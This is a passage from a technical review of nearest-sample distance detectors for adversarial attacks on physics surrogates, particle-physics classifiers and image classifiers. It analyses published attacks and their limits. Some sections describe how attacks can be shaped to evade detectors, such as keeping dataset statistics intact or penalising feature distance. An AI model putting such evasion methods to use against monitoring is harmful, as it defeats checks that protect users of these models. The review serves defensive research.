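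Mishra and colleagues use the same ratio to train the network. For a correct posterior, p(x|θ)p(θ)/q(θ|x) is the same for every θ, so they penalise variation in its logarithm. This penalty can use real measurements with unknown parameters. In the problem with ten readings, it kept the network accurate well beyond the range of its training data. It also helped in tests where a second network had to learn the likelihood.

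But neither importance sampling nor this training method can correct a mistake in the statistical model. If the likelihood leaves out an instrument fault, both methods bring the answer closer to a posterior that leaves it out too. The network may then pass the check and still give the wrong mass for a black hole.

### Particle collisions altered within measurement uncertainty

Physicists usually cannot calculate the full likelihood of a particle collision, so they test their simulations against real data. They plot one variable at a time and check correlations between pairs. A classifier may rely on more complicated patterns that these checks do not cover.

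Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, looked for changes that would pass such checks and still mislead a classifier. They gave each variable x_i an uncertainty σ_i = f_i|x_i|. In the first two of three tasks, f_i was 2 per cent for momentum across the beam, 0.1 per cent for angles and zero for electric charge. No variable could change by more than 3σ_i, so the momentum of a 50 GeV jet (a spray of particles) could change by at most 3 GeV.

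The attack increased the classifier's error subject to two penalties. The first grew as the histogram of any single variable changed, and the second was the average of (Δ_i/σ_i)², where Δ_i is the change in variable i. Flek and colleagues intended the second penalty to stop the variables from all shifting in the same direction, which random measurement errors would not do. But squaring removes the sign of each change, so this penalty limits only the size of the changes, and a shared direction would be penalized only if it altered the histograms.

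The table gives the percentage of signal events, the kind physicists want to keep, that each classifier accepted. The networks' rate of rejecting other events stayed fixed. The last column is for simple cuts, rules such as requiring a jet to exceed a certain momentum.

| Task | Network | Network, clean and altered | Simple cuts, clean and altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark pairs or W-boson pairs | About 7,000 parameters | 60.0%, 58.0% | 39.4%, 39.4% |
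| Quark or gluon jets | About 100,000 parameters | 79.4%, 78.1% | 57.1%, 56.3% |
| Missing energy above or below 60 GeV | About 400,000 parameters | 49.0%, 48.0% | 40.5%, 40.1% |

The attacks changed the classifiers' decisions for only 2 to 3 per cent of events, mostly those already close to the decision threshold. The smallest network lost the most performance, which Flek and colleagues attribute to its reliance on a few important variables. Training on both clean and altered events recovered most of the lost performance.

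The comparison with simple cuts is limited because the attack followed the network's gradients and never targeted the cuts. It shows that changes designed for the network barely affect the cuts, but the cuts might be just as easy to fool directly. For example, one of the cuts for top quarks requires the leading jet to exceed 60 GeV, and an attack on that rule could lower a jet from 61 to 59 GeV, well within the allowed change. The evaluation also lacks a control with random changes of the same size, which would have been useful because ordinary measurement errors can also carry events across a threshold.

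Flek and colleagues then trained another network to distinguish altered events from clean ones. It did no better than chance on the top-quark task, with an AUROC of 0.495, and its scores on the other tasks were also close to 0.5.

Distance to the nearest training sample would probably do no better. If the 12 inputs in the top-quark task varied independently and normally, a typical event would be about 1.5 standard deviations from the nearest of the 80,000 training events. If momentum typically varies by half its average value, the largest allowed changes to the three momenta would together move an event by about 0.2 standard deviations. If that move were at right angles to the line between the event and its nearest training event, the distance would increase only from 1.50 to 1.51.

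An optimiser produced these attacks, and real detector errors need not follow the same pattern. Flek and colleagues describe the loss as a conservative estimate within the assumed uncertainties, not as a bias guaranteed to occur in nature.

### Changes that preserve the statistics of a whole dataset

Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, fooled classifiers far more often by limiting how much the dataset as a whole changed, instead of how much each event changed. Suppose one jet's momentum rises from 40 to 60 GeV and another's falls from 60 to 40 GeV. The histogram of momenta stays the same, although both events have changed a lot.

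Their attack, called CONSERVAttack, works on one event and one variable at a time. The classifier's gradient gives the direction that increases the error. The program tries changes of several sizes in that direction and chooses the one with the smallest value of

α D_JS + β Δ_F.

Here D_JS measures the change in the variable's histogram, and Δ_F is the change in the table of correlations relative to its original size. The constants α and β weight these two changes. The program makes no change if every option would exceed a set limit, and it normally stops changing an event once the classifier mislabels it.

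The attack changed 89 per cent of decisions in a task that separates Higgs boson events from background using 30 variables. In a task with 87 variables, which separates jets from top quarks and W bosons, it changed 67.5 per cent. These rates are far above the 2 to 3 per cent that Flek and colleagues found, chiefly because this attack can move individual events beyond their measurement uncertainty. The rates are therefore of little use for judging the effect of small detector errors. Bechtle and colleagues use them to estimate an upper bound on the harm from unknown flaws in a simulation.

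It is unclear how well the changes would escape notice. In the task with 87 variables, the correlation table changed by an average of 18.2 per cent of its size. For a table that large, this means a typical correlation coefficient changed by at least 0.02, whereas chance variation in a sample of 10,000 events is about 0.01. Bechtle and colleagues judged the match by eye and acknowledge that there is no set threshold, so a formal test might have detected the change.

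Physicists often make these comparisons only in a control region, a set of events dominated by background. In another version of the attack, Bechtle and colleagues preserved the statistics in that region and allowed unlimited changes everywhere else. The classifier then failed on nearly all events outside the control region, and on almost 80 per cent overall. This is unsurprising given the freedom of the attack, but it shows that a good match in one region guarantees little about another.

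Bechtle and colleagues also trained a network to detect altered events. On the Higgs task, only about 5 to 8 per cent of events then both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. The attack had therefore changed the way many variables combine, even though it preserved the histograms and correlations. A nearest-sample distance that uses all the variables together might also detect some of these events.

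A two-variable example shows why some altered events escape detection. Signal events form a cluster in the centre, and background events form a ring around it. The attack moves background events into the centre, where they look like ordinary signal events. The detector recognised 57 per cent of the altered events and 79 per cent of the clean ones. An altered event in the middle of the cluster would also be close to a training sample, because signal events surround it. Searching only background events would give a larger distance, but an investigator would have to know the event's true class to choose that search.

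Flaws in a simulation don't depend on a particular network's weights, so attacks that work only on one network would be a poor model of them. Bechtle and colleagues therefore tested their altered Higgs events on separately trained networks with the same design, and on average about 70 per cent still caused errors. The average includes attacks tested on the network they were made for, which raises it slightly. Training on altered events reduced the rate to between 15 and 20 per cent.

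The detectors also raised false alarms. In the task with 87 variables, ten separately trained detectors flagged some clean events two, three or four times, more often than chance would predict. Bechtle and colleagues conclude that these events resemble attacked ones. Their estimate of chance assumes each clean event is equally likely to cause a false alarm. If some events are harder to classify than others, they would produce the same excess of repeated alarms, so it does not show that the simulation is wrong.

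The detectors were also tested on real collisions that the CMS experiment at CERN recorded in 2012. Even at strict thresholds, they classified about 80 per cent of these events as clean, nearly the same as for simulated events, although the results varied more between training runs. Classifiers trained on simulations often perform worse on real data. A resemblance between real and attacked events could have explained this drop, but the test showed no sign of one. Other flaws in the simulation could still be responsible, because the detectors had learned to recognise only one kind of change.

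## How does the distance treat legitimate but unusual inputs?

A legitimate input can lie as far from the stored training samples as an attacked one. It may be a rare case that could have appeared in the training data but didn't. It may come from a new range of physical conditions, such as a heat exchanger running faster than any in the training simulations. Someone may have recorded it on a finer grid, or the developers may have stored very few samples like it. A large distance does not show which of these happened, but further tests can narrow it down.

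### Gaps in the stored samples

Drawing more training samples shrinks a gap in the stored set but does not remove a real shift. Suppose the ranges of speed, temperature and heating for the heat exchanger of Roy and colleagues are each scaled to length 1. The typical distance to the nearest sample then falls from 0.05 with 1,236 random samples to about 0.012 with 100,000. But if the training range ends at 5 metres per second, a plant that runs at 6 stays at least 1.0 away however many samples are drawn. An investigator who knows the generator can therefore repeat the search with more draws and see whether the distance keeps falling or levels off.

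Inputs near the limits of the training range also look more unusual than they are. If the speed, temperature and heating are all at their maximum, training samples can only have lower values of each, so only an eighth of the space around the input can contain any. The typical distance to the nearest training sample doubles to about 0.10, even though a generator that draws each setting uniformly is as likely to produce such an input as one in the middle of the range.

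With dozens of independent settings, drawing more samples barely reduces the distance, so this test becomes impractical. An investigator who can recover the settings from the input can more easily check them against their known ranges.

A training set built from a few long simulations can hold thousands of states and still leave large gaps in its coverage of the system's possible behavior. *Active Learning with Selective Time-Step Acquisition for PDEs* compares 260 states from 10 complete fluid simulations with 260 states picked at random from 128 simulations. In a plot of a network's internal features, the states from the 10 simulations formed clusters, while the randomly picked states were visibly more spread out.

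The same clustering can make the baseline distances too small. If developers hold out single states but keep the rest of each simulation in the reference set, every held-out state has a near neighbour from a moment earlier or later. A legitimate state from a new simulation then looks suspicious by comparison. Developers can avoid this by holding out whole simulations.

Developers sometimes leave out valid states on purpose. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, simulated a fluid driven by a wave-shaped force for 600 frames and discarded the first 500, so the stored data began after the flow had settled. A state from the start-up period obeys the same equation, but it is outside the training distribution because the procedure discards all such states. Drawing more training samples the same way would not bring the nearest one closer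 to that state.

### How errors change under legitimate shifts

Chu and colleagues tested how physics foundation models, large networks meant for reuse across many equations, perform under known kinds of distribution shift. They used five network designs, each with one version trained from scratch and three pretrained versions of different sizes. They trained these on eight equations with three mixtures of data and measured the error at five prediction horizons. With 25 test conditions, this gave 60,000 measurements.

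The 25 conditions form a 5 × 5 grid. One axis is the complexity of the starting field, which for the wave equation is the number of bumps, from one to five. The other axis, which Chu and colleagues call dynamic scale, is the time between the frames that the network receives. They varied it by keeping every frame of a simulation, every second frame, and so on up to every fifth. With larger gaps, the field changes more from one frame to the next, although the equation and its physical constants stay the same. In the wave simulations, a wave moves 0.64 of a grid cell between frames when the network receives every frame, and 3.2 cells when it receives every fifth.

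Training covered only three cells on the diagonal of this grid: simple fields with every second frame, medium fields with every third, and complex fields with every fourth. The networks received five frames and predicted the next ten. The table gives averages over all networks and equations, with the training data split equally among the three cells. The last column divides each network's error by its error in the trained cells before averaging.

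| Test condition | Cells | Average error | Average ratio to trained cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 3 | 22.5% | 1.00 |
| New combination of trained settings | 6 | 28.2% | 2.57 |
| Starting field outside the training range | 6 | 28.7% | 2.55 |
| Frame spacing outside the training range | 6 | 42.8% | 4.75 |
| Both outside the training range | 4 | 41.9% | 4.75 |

Moving outside the training ranges of both starting fields and frame spacings (the last row) raised the error no more than moving outside the range of frame spacings alone. Starting fields outside the training range raised it about as much as new combinations of familiar settings did. Error therefore did not simply grow with distance from the training conditions.

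The results differed widely between equations, which the averages don't show. For the wave equation, both untrained frame spacings raised the error to about nine times its trained level for most starting fields. For three other equations, which describe reacting chemicals, a driven fluid and a chaotic pattern, some untrained cells had errors close to or below the trained level, especially with simpler starting fields. Simpler fields are probably easier to predict, which can outweigh their unfamiliarity.

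A minority of very large values pulled the average ratio for frame spacings outside the range up to 4.75; the median was only 1.9. A high ratio can also reflect good performance on familiar data. For example, a network whose error rises from 1 to 9 per cent has a ratio of 9 but is still more accurate than one that stays at 20 per cent. Among the pretrained networks, the average ratio for untrained frame spacings rose from 4.22 for the small versions to 6.28 for the large ones. Chu and colleagues found that larger versions often improved more in the trained cells than in the others.

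When Chu and colleagues shifted the training data from mostly simple cases to mostly complex ones, the error for untrained frame spacings fell only from 43.6 to 42.4 per cent.

Shikhman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, compared three kinds of neural operator on five equations. They were the Fourier neural operator (FNO), the DeepONet, and the convolutional neural operator (CNO), which combines neighbouring points at several scales. He trained 50 networks for each pairing of operator and equation, 750 in all, from different random starts. For each test, he divided a network's worst error under the changed conditions by its error on ordinary test data. The table gives the average of this ratio for a selection of his tests.

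| Equation | Change in the test | FNO | DeepONet | CNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | Different grid resolution | 18.4 | 1.9 | 1.05 |
| Poisson | Small input perturbations | 11.2 | 1.5 | 1.06 |
| Nonlinear Schrödinger | Stronger nonlinearity | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Nonlinear Schrödinger | Different grid resolution | 1.02 | 0.99 | 2.2 |
| Navier–Stokes | Lower viscosity | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Navier–Stokes | Longer prediction | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
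| Black–Scholes | New kind of payoff | 6.3 | 2.3 | 12.2 |

The most damaging change differs by equation. For Navier–Stokes, every network did poorly on long predictions. For Black–Scholes, which prices financial options, the main difficulty was an unfamiliar payoff (the rule for what an option pays when it expires).

The network design matters as much. A new grid multiplied the FNO's error on the Poisson equation by 18 but hardly affected the CNO's. On the Schrödinger equation, the CNO's error rose instead. Shikhman's interpretation is that the Poisson equation smooths its inputs, so a network can do well on ordinary data by getting the long wavelengths right, which suits the FNO. He suggests that a new grid or a small perturbation tests the response to fine detail, where the CNO's local calculations may help. The FNO also had the lowest error on ordinary Poisson data and the CNO the highest,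 which exaggerates the difference between their relative increases in error.

The ratio can differ even between copies of the same design. For the CNO with new payoffs, it averaged 12.2 across the 50 copies, with a standard deviation of 7.8.

### Why distance alone does not predict error

If an FNO and a CNO were trained on the same Poisson data, a test input would have the same nearest-sample distance for both. Any rule that predicts error from that distance alone would then predict the same error for both, but their errors differ in Shikhman's results.

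An input on a different grid can also be close to the training data and still cause a failure. The distance between a field with 256 values and one with 128 is undefined until the investigator puts both on the same grid. A smooth field may then match a training sample almost exactly, but the network processes all 256 values and can still fail.

In the Navier–Stokes tests, lowering the viscosity changed the physics but raised the error by only 3 to 6 per cent of its usual value. Predicting further ahead roughly tripled the error, although the starting input can be ordinary. Measuring the distance from that input to the nearest training sample would not detect this failure.

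Shikhman gives a bound that explains why long predictions are difficult. If the network's error in one step is never more than ε, and the network multiplies any difference between two states by at most L, then the error after m steps is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(m−1)).

Suppose ε is 0.01 and a prediction takes 20 steps. The error is at most 0.088 if L = 0.9 and at most 0.57 if L = 1.1, so two networks with the same one-step error can have very different long-term errors.

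The bound holds only while ε covers every state that the prediction visits, and distance becomes more informative when it no longer does. Zhao and Li (2024) studied simulations in which a network replaces one slow part of the solver, such as calculating a fluid's pressure, in *Mitigating Distribution Shift in Machine Learning-Augmented Hybrid Simulation*. As in the turbulence rollouts, each error moves the state further from the training data, where the network is less accurate. Zhao and Li found that the simulation error was correlated with the amount of distribution shift.

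They then trained networks with a penalty for steps that moved the simulation away from the surface on which the training states lie. The penalty made long simulations much more accurate, which suggests that leaving the training data contributed to the errors. But it could also have helped in other ways, for example by making the network respond more smoothly.

These findings are compatible with the two benchmarks, because Zhao and Li followed simulations as they drifted from the training data, while the benchmarks compared different equations, networks and kinds of shift. Distance can be a useful warning for one network and one kind of drift if developers first measure how distance relates to error in that setting. A threshold from one network could mislead them if they applied it to another.

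### Inputs that differ only in scale

Some inputs look far from the training data only because of their units or size. *Buckingham π-Invariant Test-Time Projection for Robust PDE Surrogate Modeling* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the Buckingham π theorem to recognise such cases. The theorem says that a physical law can be written in terms of dimensionless groups, which are combinations of quantities whose units cancel. Two systems with the same shape and the same values of these groups have the same solution apart from its scale.

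For steady heat conduction, the group is

π = qL² / (kΔT),

where q is the heat produced per unit volume, L is the size of the object, k is its thermal conductivity and ΔT is the temperature difference across its boundaries. The symbol π here is a name for the group and has nothing to do with the number 3.14.

Three flat walls produce heat evenly throughout, and each has one face that is warmer than the other by ΔT. Solving the heat equation shows that the middle of each wall is warmer than the cool face by (1/2 + π/8)ΔT.

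| | Wall A | Wall B | Wall C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductivity k, in W/(m·K) | 10 | 200 | 10 |
| Heat source q, in W/m³ | 100,000 | 2,000 | 400,000 |
| Temperature difference ΔT, in K | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Thickness L, in m | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Dimensionless group π | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Middle of the wall above the cool face, in K | 37.5 | 3.75 | 75 |

Walls A and B differ by a factor of 10 or more in every input, yet they reduce to the same scaled problem. In both, the temperature in the middle is three-quarters of the way from the cool face's temperature to the warm face's. Wall C differs from A only in its heat source, but its middle is hotter than either face.

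A distance based on the raw inputs treats B as less familiar than C, even though B has the same π as A and C does not. The quantities vary by factors, so it makes sense to compare their logarithms. In base-10 logarithms, B is 2.57 from A and C is only 0.60 from A. Lee and colleagues split the difference between two inputs into a part that changes only the scale and a part that changes π. The second part has length 0 for B and 0.23 for C, so by this measure B would be more familiar than C if A were the only training sample.

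Their method uses this split to help a surrogate with inputs far outside its usual range:

1. Find the training sample with the smallest difference in the part that changes π.
2. Rescale the new input to bring it as close as possible to that sample without changing π.
3. Run the surrogate on the rescaled input.
4. Undo the scaling in the surrogate's output.

Multiplying k by 0.05, q by 50, ΔT by 10 and L by 0.1 turns wall B into wall A. An accurate surrogate then predicts 37.5 K for the middle of the wall without further training. Dividing by 10, the factor for ΔT, gives the correct 3.75 K for wall B.

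Lee and colleagues tested the method on heat conduction and on the stretching of elastic materials. In the heat problem, the training heat sources went up to 10^7.5 (about 32 million) watts per cubic metre, and the test sources ranged from there to 10^12. The method reduced the average error by up to about 91 per cent. To speed up the search, they grouped the training samples into clusters and compared each new input only with the cluster centres. They also adjusted the training heat sources to spread the values of π evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that more new inputs would have a close match.

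The raw distance was partly right about wall B. A surrogate trained on inputs near wall A's has no training data with values like wall B's, so it may fail there even though the training data cover the same physics. The dimensionless distance shows this coverage, but the coverage makes the prediction more reliable only if someone rescales the input before running the surrogate.

The method also depends on choosing the right groups. If the conductivity changed with temperature, π alone would no longer determine the scaled solution, and walls A and B might behave differently. Some inputs are new in their physics as well as their scale. In slides for the paper, Lee and colleagues report that rescaling still helps when π lies outside the training range, but the benefit shrinks as π moves further from that range.

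A more serious limitation for detecting attacks is that an attacker can change an input without changing π. Real inputs are often fields whose values vary from place to place, and the heat source may be zero at some points, which would make π zero there. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate π from the average of each field. If an attacker raises the heat source at one point and lowers it by the same amount at another, the average and π stay the same. To detect this, an investigator would also have to compare the patterns of the rescaled fields, either point by point or with one of the other distances described earlier.

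### Single states and whole trajectories

A surrogate that predicts how a system develops produces a trajectory, a sequence of states over time. Each state can look ordinary even when the trajectory is impossible. This problem arises in *Active Learning with Selective Time-Step Acquisition for PDEs*, which reduces the simulation needed for training by running the solver only for selected steps and using the surrogate for the others. A solver step may therefore start from a state that the surrogate predicted incorrectly.

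On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of chaotic patterns such as flickering flame fronts, this produced sequences that were visibly wrong, although, as described earlier, few single states looked unusual in a plot of the network's internal features. The researchers concluded that the states were not unusual enough to do much harm. The training results support this conclusion, since even when the method started from a single trajectory, it generally produced better surrogates than the usual approach of simulating whole trajectories.

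The method can tolerate wrong trajectories because the solver calculates the correct next state from any given state. Each pair of states is then a valid training example, even if the full sequence could never occur. But the plot showed only the main directions in which the features vary, so it could have missed unusual detail in other directions.

Some generated states were unusual on their own. For another equation, which describes shallow-water waves, a few states had values so large that the solver crashed. An absolute value above 10 was a reliable warning sign. In one experiment, 13 solver steps failed this way in the first round and none failed this way afterwards.

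A travelling wave illustrates how the result depends on the unit of comparison. Suppose every state is a sine wave of the same height, and the wave advances by 10 degrees between consecutive frames of a simulation. If training uses every second, third or fourth frame, as in the benchmark of Chu and colleagues, the wave advances by 20, 30 or 40 degrees between training frames. In a new sequence that uses every fifth frame, it advances by 50 degrees.

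The training waves pass through every position, so with enough training data each frame of the new sequence has an almost exact match, and the frame-by-frame distance is close to zero. The best match for the whole five-frame sequence, however, is a training wave that advances by 40 degrees per frame. If the two coincide in the middle frame, they are 10 degrees apart in the adjacent frames and 20 degrees apart in the first and last. The root-mean-square difference is about 25 per cent of the size of the wave.

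Much the same probably happened in the benchmark's wave tests. When the starting field was of a kind used in training, the networks received frames from a period of the simulation that training had also covered. Only the time between frames was new, yet the error rose about ninefold. Chu and colleagues did not measure distances to the nearest training sample, but comparing single frames with the training data would probably have revealed nothing unusual.

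Comparing longer sequences doesn't always help, especially for chaotic systems. At the growth rate Dai and colleagues measured for turbulence, a tiny difference between two flows would grow more than 20,000-fold in 12 turnover times unless it first became as large as the flow. A long legitimate trajectory is therefore unlikely to have a close match in any training set of practical size, so its distance would be large even without an attack.

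Long sequences can also hide a brief alteration. If an attacker changes one frame out of 20 by 10 per cent of its size, the root-mean-square change over the whole sequence is only 2.2 per cent. For a surrogate that receives five frames at a time, an investigator could compare five-frame sequences to detect impossible motion and single frames to detect alterations to one frame.

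## When can the distance separate attacks from unusual inputs?

The distance to the nearest reference sample can reveal an attack only if the attack changes that distance by more than it normally varies among ordinary inputs. Many attacks are too small to do this, even when they cause large errors in the prediction. An attacked input that does stand out can still be confused with the valid but distant inputs described above, which also have large distances.

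### A limit from the triangle inequality

The triangle inequality, which earlier gave a minimum for the parent's distance, also limits how often an alarm can catch attacks. If a change δ has length at most ε, then in the same norm

|d(x + δ) − d(x)| ≤ ε.

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever the distance exceeds a threshold τ. An attacked input can set it off only if its parent was already farther than τ − ε from every reference sample. Therefore

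detection rate ≤ share of parent inputs with d(x) > τ − ε.

The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs with d(x) > τ. The attack can trigger additional alarms only on inputs whose original distances lie within ε below τ.

Suppose the distances of ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0.20 and standard deviation 0.03, and the attacker picks parent inputs at random. A threshold of 0.249 gives 5 per cent false alarms. An attack with a budget of 0.01 can set off the alarm only if its parent's distance exceeds 0.239, which is true of about 9.5 per cent of inputs. The monitor therefore misses at least 90 per cent of attacks. The table repeats the calculation for larger budgets.

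| Budget ε | Highest possible detection rate | Detection rate if the change is perpendicular to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 5.1% |
| 0.03 | 26% | 5.7% |
| 0.05 | 51% | 7.0% |
| 0.10 | 95% | 17% |

The middle column assumes that every attack pushes its input directly away from the nearest sample, which does not in itself increase the model's error. The last column is more realistic when inputs have many dimensions, and there even a change half as long as the typical distance usually goes undetected. An attacker who can measure the distances can avoid detection entirely by altering only parents closer than 0.239 to their nearest sample, with a budget of 0.01.

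The same limit applies to any score that changes no faster than the input does, such as the average distance to the ten nearest samples.

Batches of inputs are easier to judge than single ones. The average distance of 100 ordinary inputs varies with a standard deviation of only 0.003, so a shift of 0.01 in the average would stand out. But if the changes are perpendicular to the gaps, the average shifts by only about 0.00026, and detecting it as reliably would take about 150,000 attacked inputs.

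A test that compares whole distributions can need far fewer examples. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that 50 misclassified adversarial examples per class were enough to show a measurable difference from the training data. The test does not identify which inputs someone altered, and a batch from a new operating range would also differ from the training data.

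### Distances that magnify some directions

The limit holds for every distance, but ε has to be measured in that distance, so the investigator can get around the limit by choosing a distance in which the perturbation is larger. In the whitened distance, a change of 0.01 has a length of 10 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.001, but a length of only 0.02 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5.

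If ordinary inputs lie 5.0 whitened units from their nearest samples on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a threshold of 5.8 gives 5 per cent false alarms. A perpendicular change of length 10 raises a distance of 5.0 to 11.2, far above the threshold. The change of length 0.02 raises the detection rate from 5 per cent to at most 5.4 per cent. The altered Fourier coefficient in the earlier example therefore stood out in the whitened distance but not in the L2 distance.

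Attacks on photographs leave traces in directions along which ordinary images hardly vary. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, whitened each image and measured how strongly its coefficients varied in those directions, without searching for a nearest sample. This measure perfectly separated ordinary images from those attacked in a single large step on three image collections. For attacks that took many small steps, its AUROC was 1.00 on handwritten digits and 0.92 and 0.93 on the other two collections.

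On the digits, every single-step attack scored more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for ordinary images. The scores are probably this extreme mainly because pixels near the edge of a digit image are almost always black, and whitening divides by their tiny spread. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to build attacks that scored like ordinary images. They failed on every digit and on 92 per cent of the small colour photographs they tried from CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that later attacks may bypass the detector.

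Measuring distance between a network's internal features can also magnify an attack. If the features change by at most L times as much as the input, an attack of size ε can change the feature distance by up to Lε, and L can be large. But the feature distance still doesn't reflect input differences that don't change the features, as in the earlier example of dogs and cats.

No choice of weights helps the distance detect an attacker's change along a direction in which ordinary inputs vary widely. If an attacker changes the heat exchanger's inlet speed from 4.3 to 4.6 metres per second, giving speed more weight enlarges the attacker's change and the ordinary differences in speed by the same factor.

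### Why dimension matters

Distances between random points become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. If each point has n independent values, the squared distance between two points is a sum of n terms, so its average grows in proportion to n but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n. With 10,000 samples of 100 independent, normally distributed values each, the farthest sample from a typical input is about 60 per cent farther away than the nearest. With 1,000 values per sample it is about 16 per cent farther, and with 10,000 values about 5 per cent.

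Researchers disagree about how much this harms a nearest-neighbour search. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) argues that the search becomes ill-posed, because small perturbations or noise can change which sample is nearest. In simulations from *The Curse Revisited* (2021), the relative difference in distance between near and far points vanished in every setting, but in some settings the search still almost always matched a noisy point to its true neighbour. The result depended on how the true distances grew compared with the noise.

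An attack detector depends more on the size of the distance than on which sample is nearest, so concentration can help it by making ordinary distances predictable. In the example with normally distributed values, the typical distance between two points rises from 14 to 141 as the number of values grows from 100 to 10,000, while its standard deviation stays close to 1. If an attacker changes every value by 0.1, in a direction perpendicular to the line between the points, the distance increases by 0.035 with 100 values and by 0.35 with 10,000. If the perturbation instead has a fixed total length of 1, the increase falls from 0.035 to 0.0035. Higher dimension therefore makes attacks easier to detect when the change to each value is limited, but harder when the total length is limited.

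The relevant dimension is often much lower than the number of input values. For example, the heat exchanger's 102 inputs vary in only three independent ways. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) finds that distances concentrate more slowly when the dimensions depend on one another, and that larger databases make nearest-neighbour search more meaningful. Nearest-neighbour classifiers work reasonably well on many high-dimensional datasets, and *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) suggests low intrinsic dimension as one possible reason.

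There are several ways to estimate this effective dimension. One that Pestov (2010), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality*, describes as easy to compute uses the distances between random pairs of samples. With μ for their mean and σ for their standard deviation, the estimate is μ²/(2σ²), which comes to about n for n independent, normally distributed values of equal spread. Another is the participation ratio,

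d_PR = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²,

where λ_j is the variance of the data along its jth main direction. For the 32 Fourier coefficients in the earlier example, the ratio is only about 1.2, because the first coefficient accounts for most of the variance. Whitening gives every direction equal variance and so raises it to 32.

Low effective dimension helps detection because a modest number of samples can cover the few directions in which inputs vary, which keeps ordinary distances small. A change in any other direction then makes up more of the total distance. For example, a perpendicular change of 0.10 raises a distance of 0.05 to 0.112, but raises a distance of 1.0 only to 1.005.

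The sets of images that classifiers accept seem to have a much higher effective dimension than photographs do. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured effective dimension by the participation ratio for CIFAR-10, whose images each have 3,072 colour values. Within one class of photographs, such as cats, the ratio was about 10. They also adjusted random noise until a standard classifier assigned it to the class with more than 90 per cent confidence. The resulting images still look like noise to a person, and their participation ratio was about 3,060. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the classifier accepts exponentially more images as cats than people would. They call this exponential misalignment.

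On their account, attacks can be tiny because a region that extends in almost every direction passes close to every image. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space. If the ellipsoid is large enough, its expected squared distance from a random image is about (D − d)/6, or a sixth for each dimension it lacks. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had regions of lower dimension, and random images lay farther from those regions. Even the most robust networks had participation ratios, a measure of dimension, of about 250.

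The two measurements are not fully independent. The search starts from noise that varies in all 3,072 directions, so if it moves only a short way, the points it finds will still vary in most of them. The experiments also concern classifiers, whereas a surrogate that predicts a continuous field has no class regions.

The findings of Salvatore and colleagues suggest why whitening helps so much in detecting attacks on photographs. Even a tiny attack can change a photograph in thousands of directions in which photographs hardly vary.

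### Tests on image classifiers

Song and colleagues tested attacks on CIFAR-10 that could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Their generative model generally gave the attacked images much lower probabilities than ordinary ones, but it also gave low probabilities to images with random changes of the same size. The classifier still labelled 87 per cent of the randomly changed images correctly, whereas two of the attacks reduced its accuracy to zero. A low probability therefore suggested that an image had been altered, but not whether the alteration would cause the classifier to mislabel it.

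The generative model also detected changes that made an image less probable far more easily than changes that made it more probable. A nearest-sample alarm has a similar weakness, because a change towards the nearest sample reduces the distance.

Cohen and colleagues built a detector that combines nearest neighbours with estimates of which training images helped the classifier. In tests with six attacks and three image collections, it performed better than earlier detectors. But they discarded every ordinary photograph that the classifier got wrong, so the tests left out the legitimate inputs that are easiest to mistake for attacks.

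An early detector by Ma and colleagues measured how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from an image. Its training data included images with random noise as examples of non-attacks. This is a sensible response to the problem with random changes, but noisy images are only one kind of unusual input.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) directly compares adversarial examples with unfamiliar photographs. Borji measured how often two detectors flagged different kinds of image, with thresholds set so that each wrongly flagged 5 per cent of held-out CIFAR-10 photographs. One detector used the Mahalanobis distance between features, and the other flagged images on which the classifier had low confidence.

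| Images | Flagged by feature distance | Flagged by low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small attacks that change the label | 98% | 0% |
| Photographs of house numbers, a subject absent from training | 70% | 53% |
| Large changes that keep the label | 100% | 0% |

The feature distance flagged nearly all the small attacks, but it also flagged most of the house numbers. If the two were equally common, attacks would account for only 58 per cent of their combined alarms.

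Using the distance and confidence detectors together would better separate attacks from unfamiliar images. At least 98 per cent of the small attacks had features far from the training samples but did not have low confidence. The published percentages imply that the same was true of between 17 and 47 per cent of the house-number images, which would make this combination roughly two to six times as common among the attacks. These figures come from one network and one unfamiliar subject, so the ratio could differ for other kinds of unfamiliar image.

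The attack in the last row of the table reverses the usual goal. Borji altered photographs until people could no longer recognise them, but the classifier still gave the correct label with almost complete confidence. A nearest-neighbour detector that compared only the angles between feature vectors never flagged the standard version of these images. A detector using the Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them. When Borji added a small penalty on that distance to the attack, its detection rate fell to zero, and at least 99 per cent of the images kept their label. The pixel changes were as large as before, so a distance between the raw images might still have detected these images.

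The same experiments support setting thresholds on held-out inputs. When Borji calibrated one detector on the data he had used to fit it, the detector seemed to resist the improved attack, but its real false-alarm rate was 77 per cent.

### Attacks from inside the training distribution

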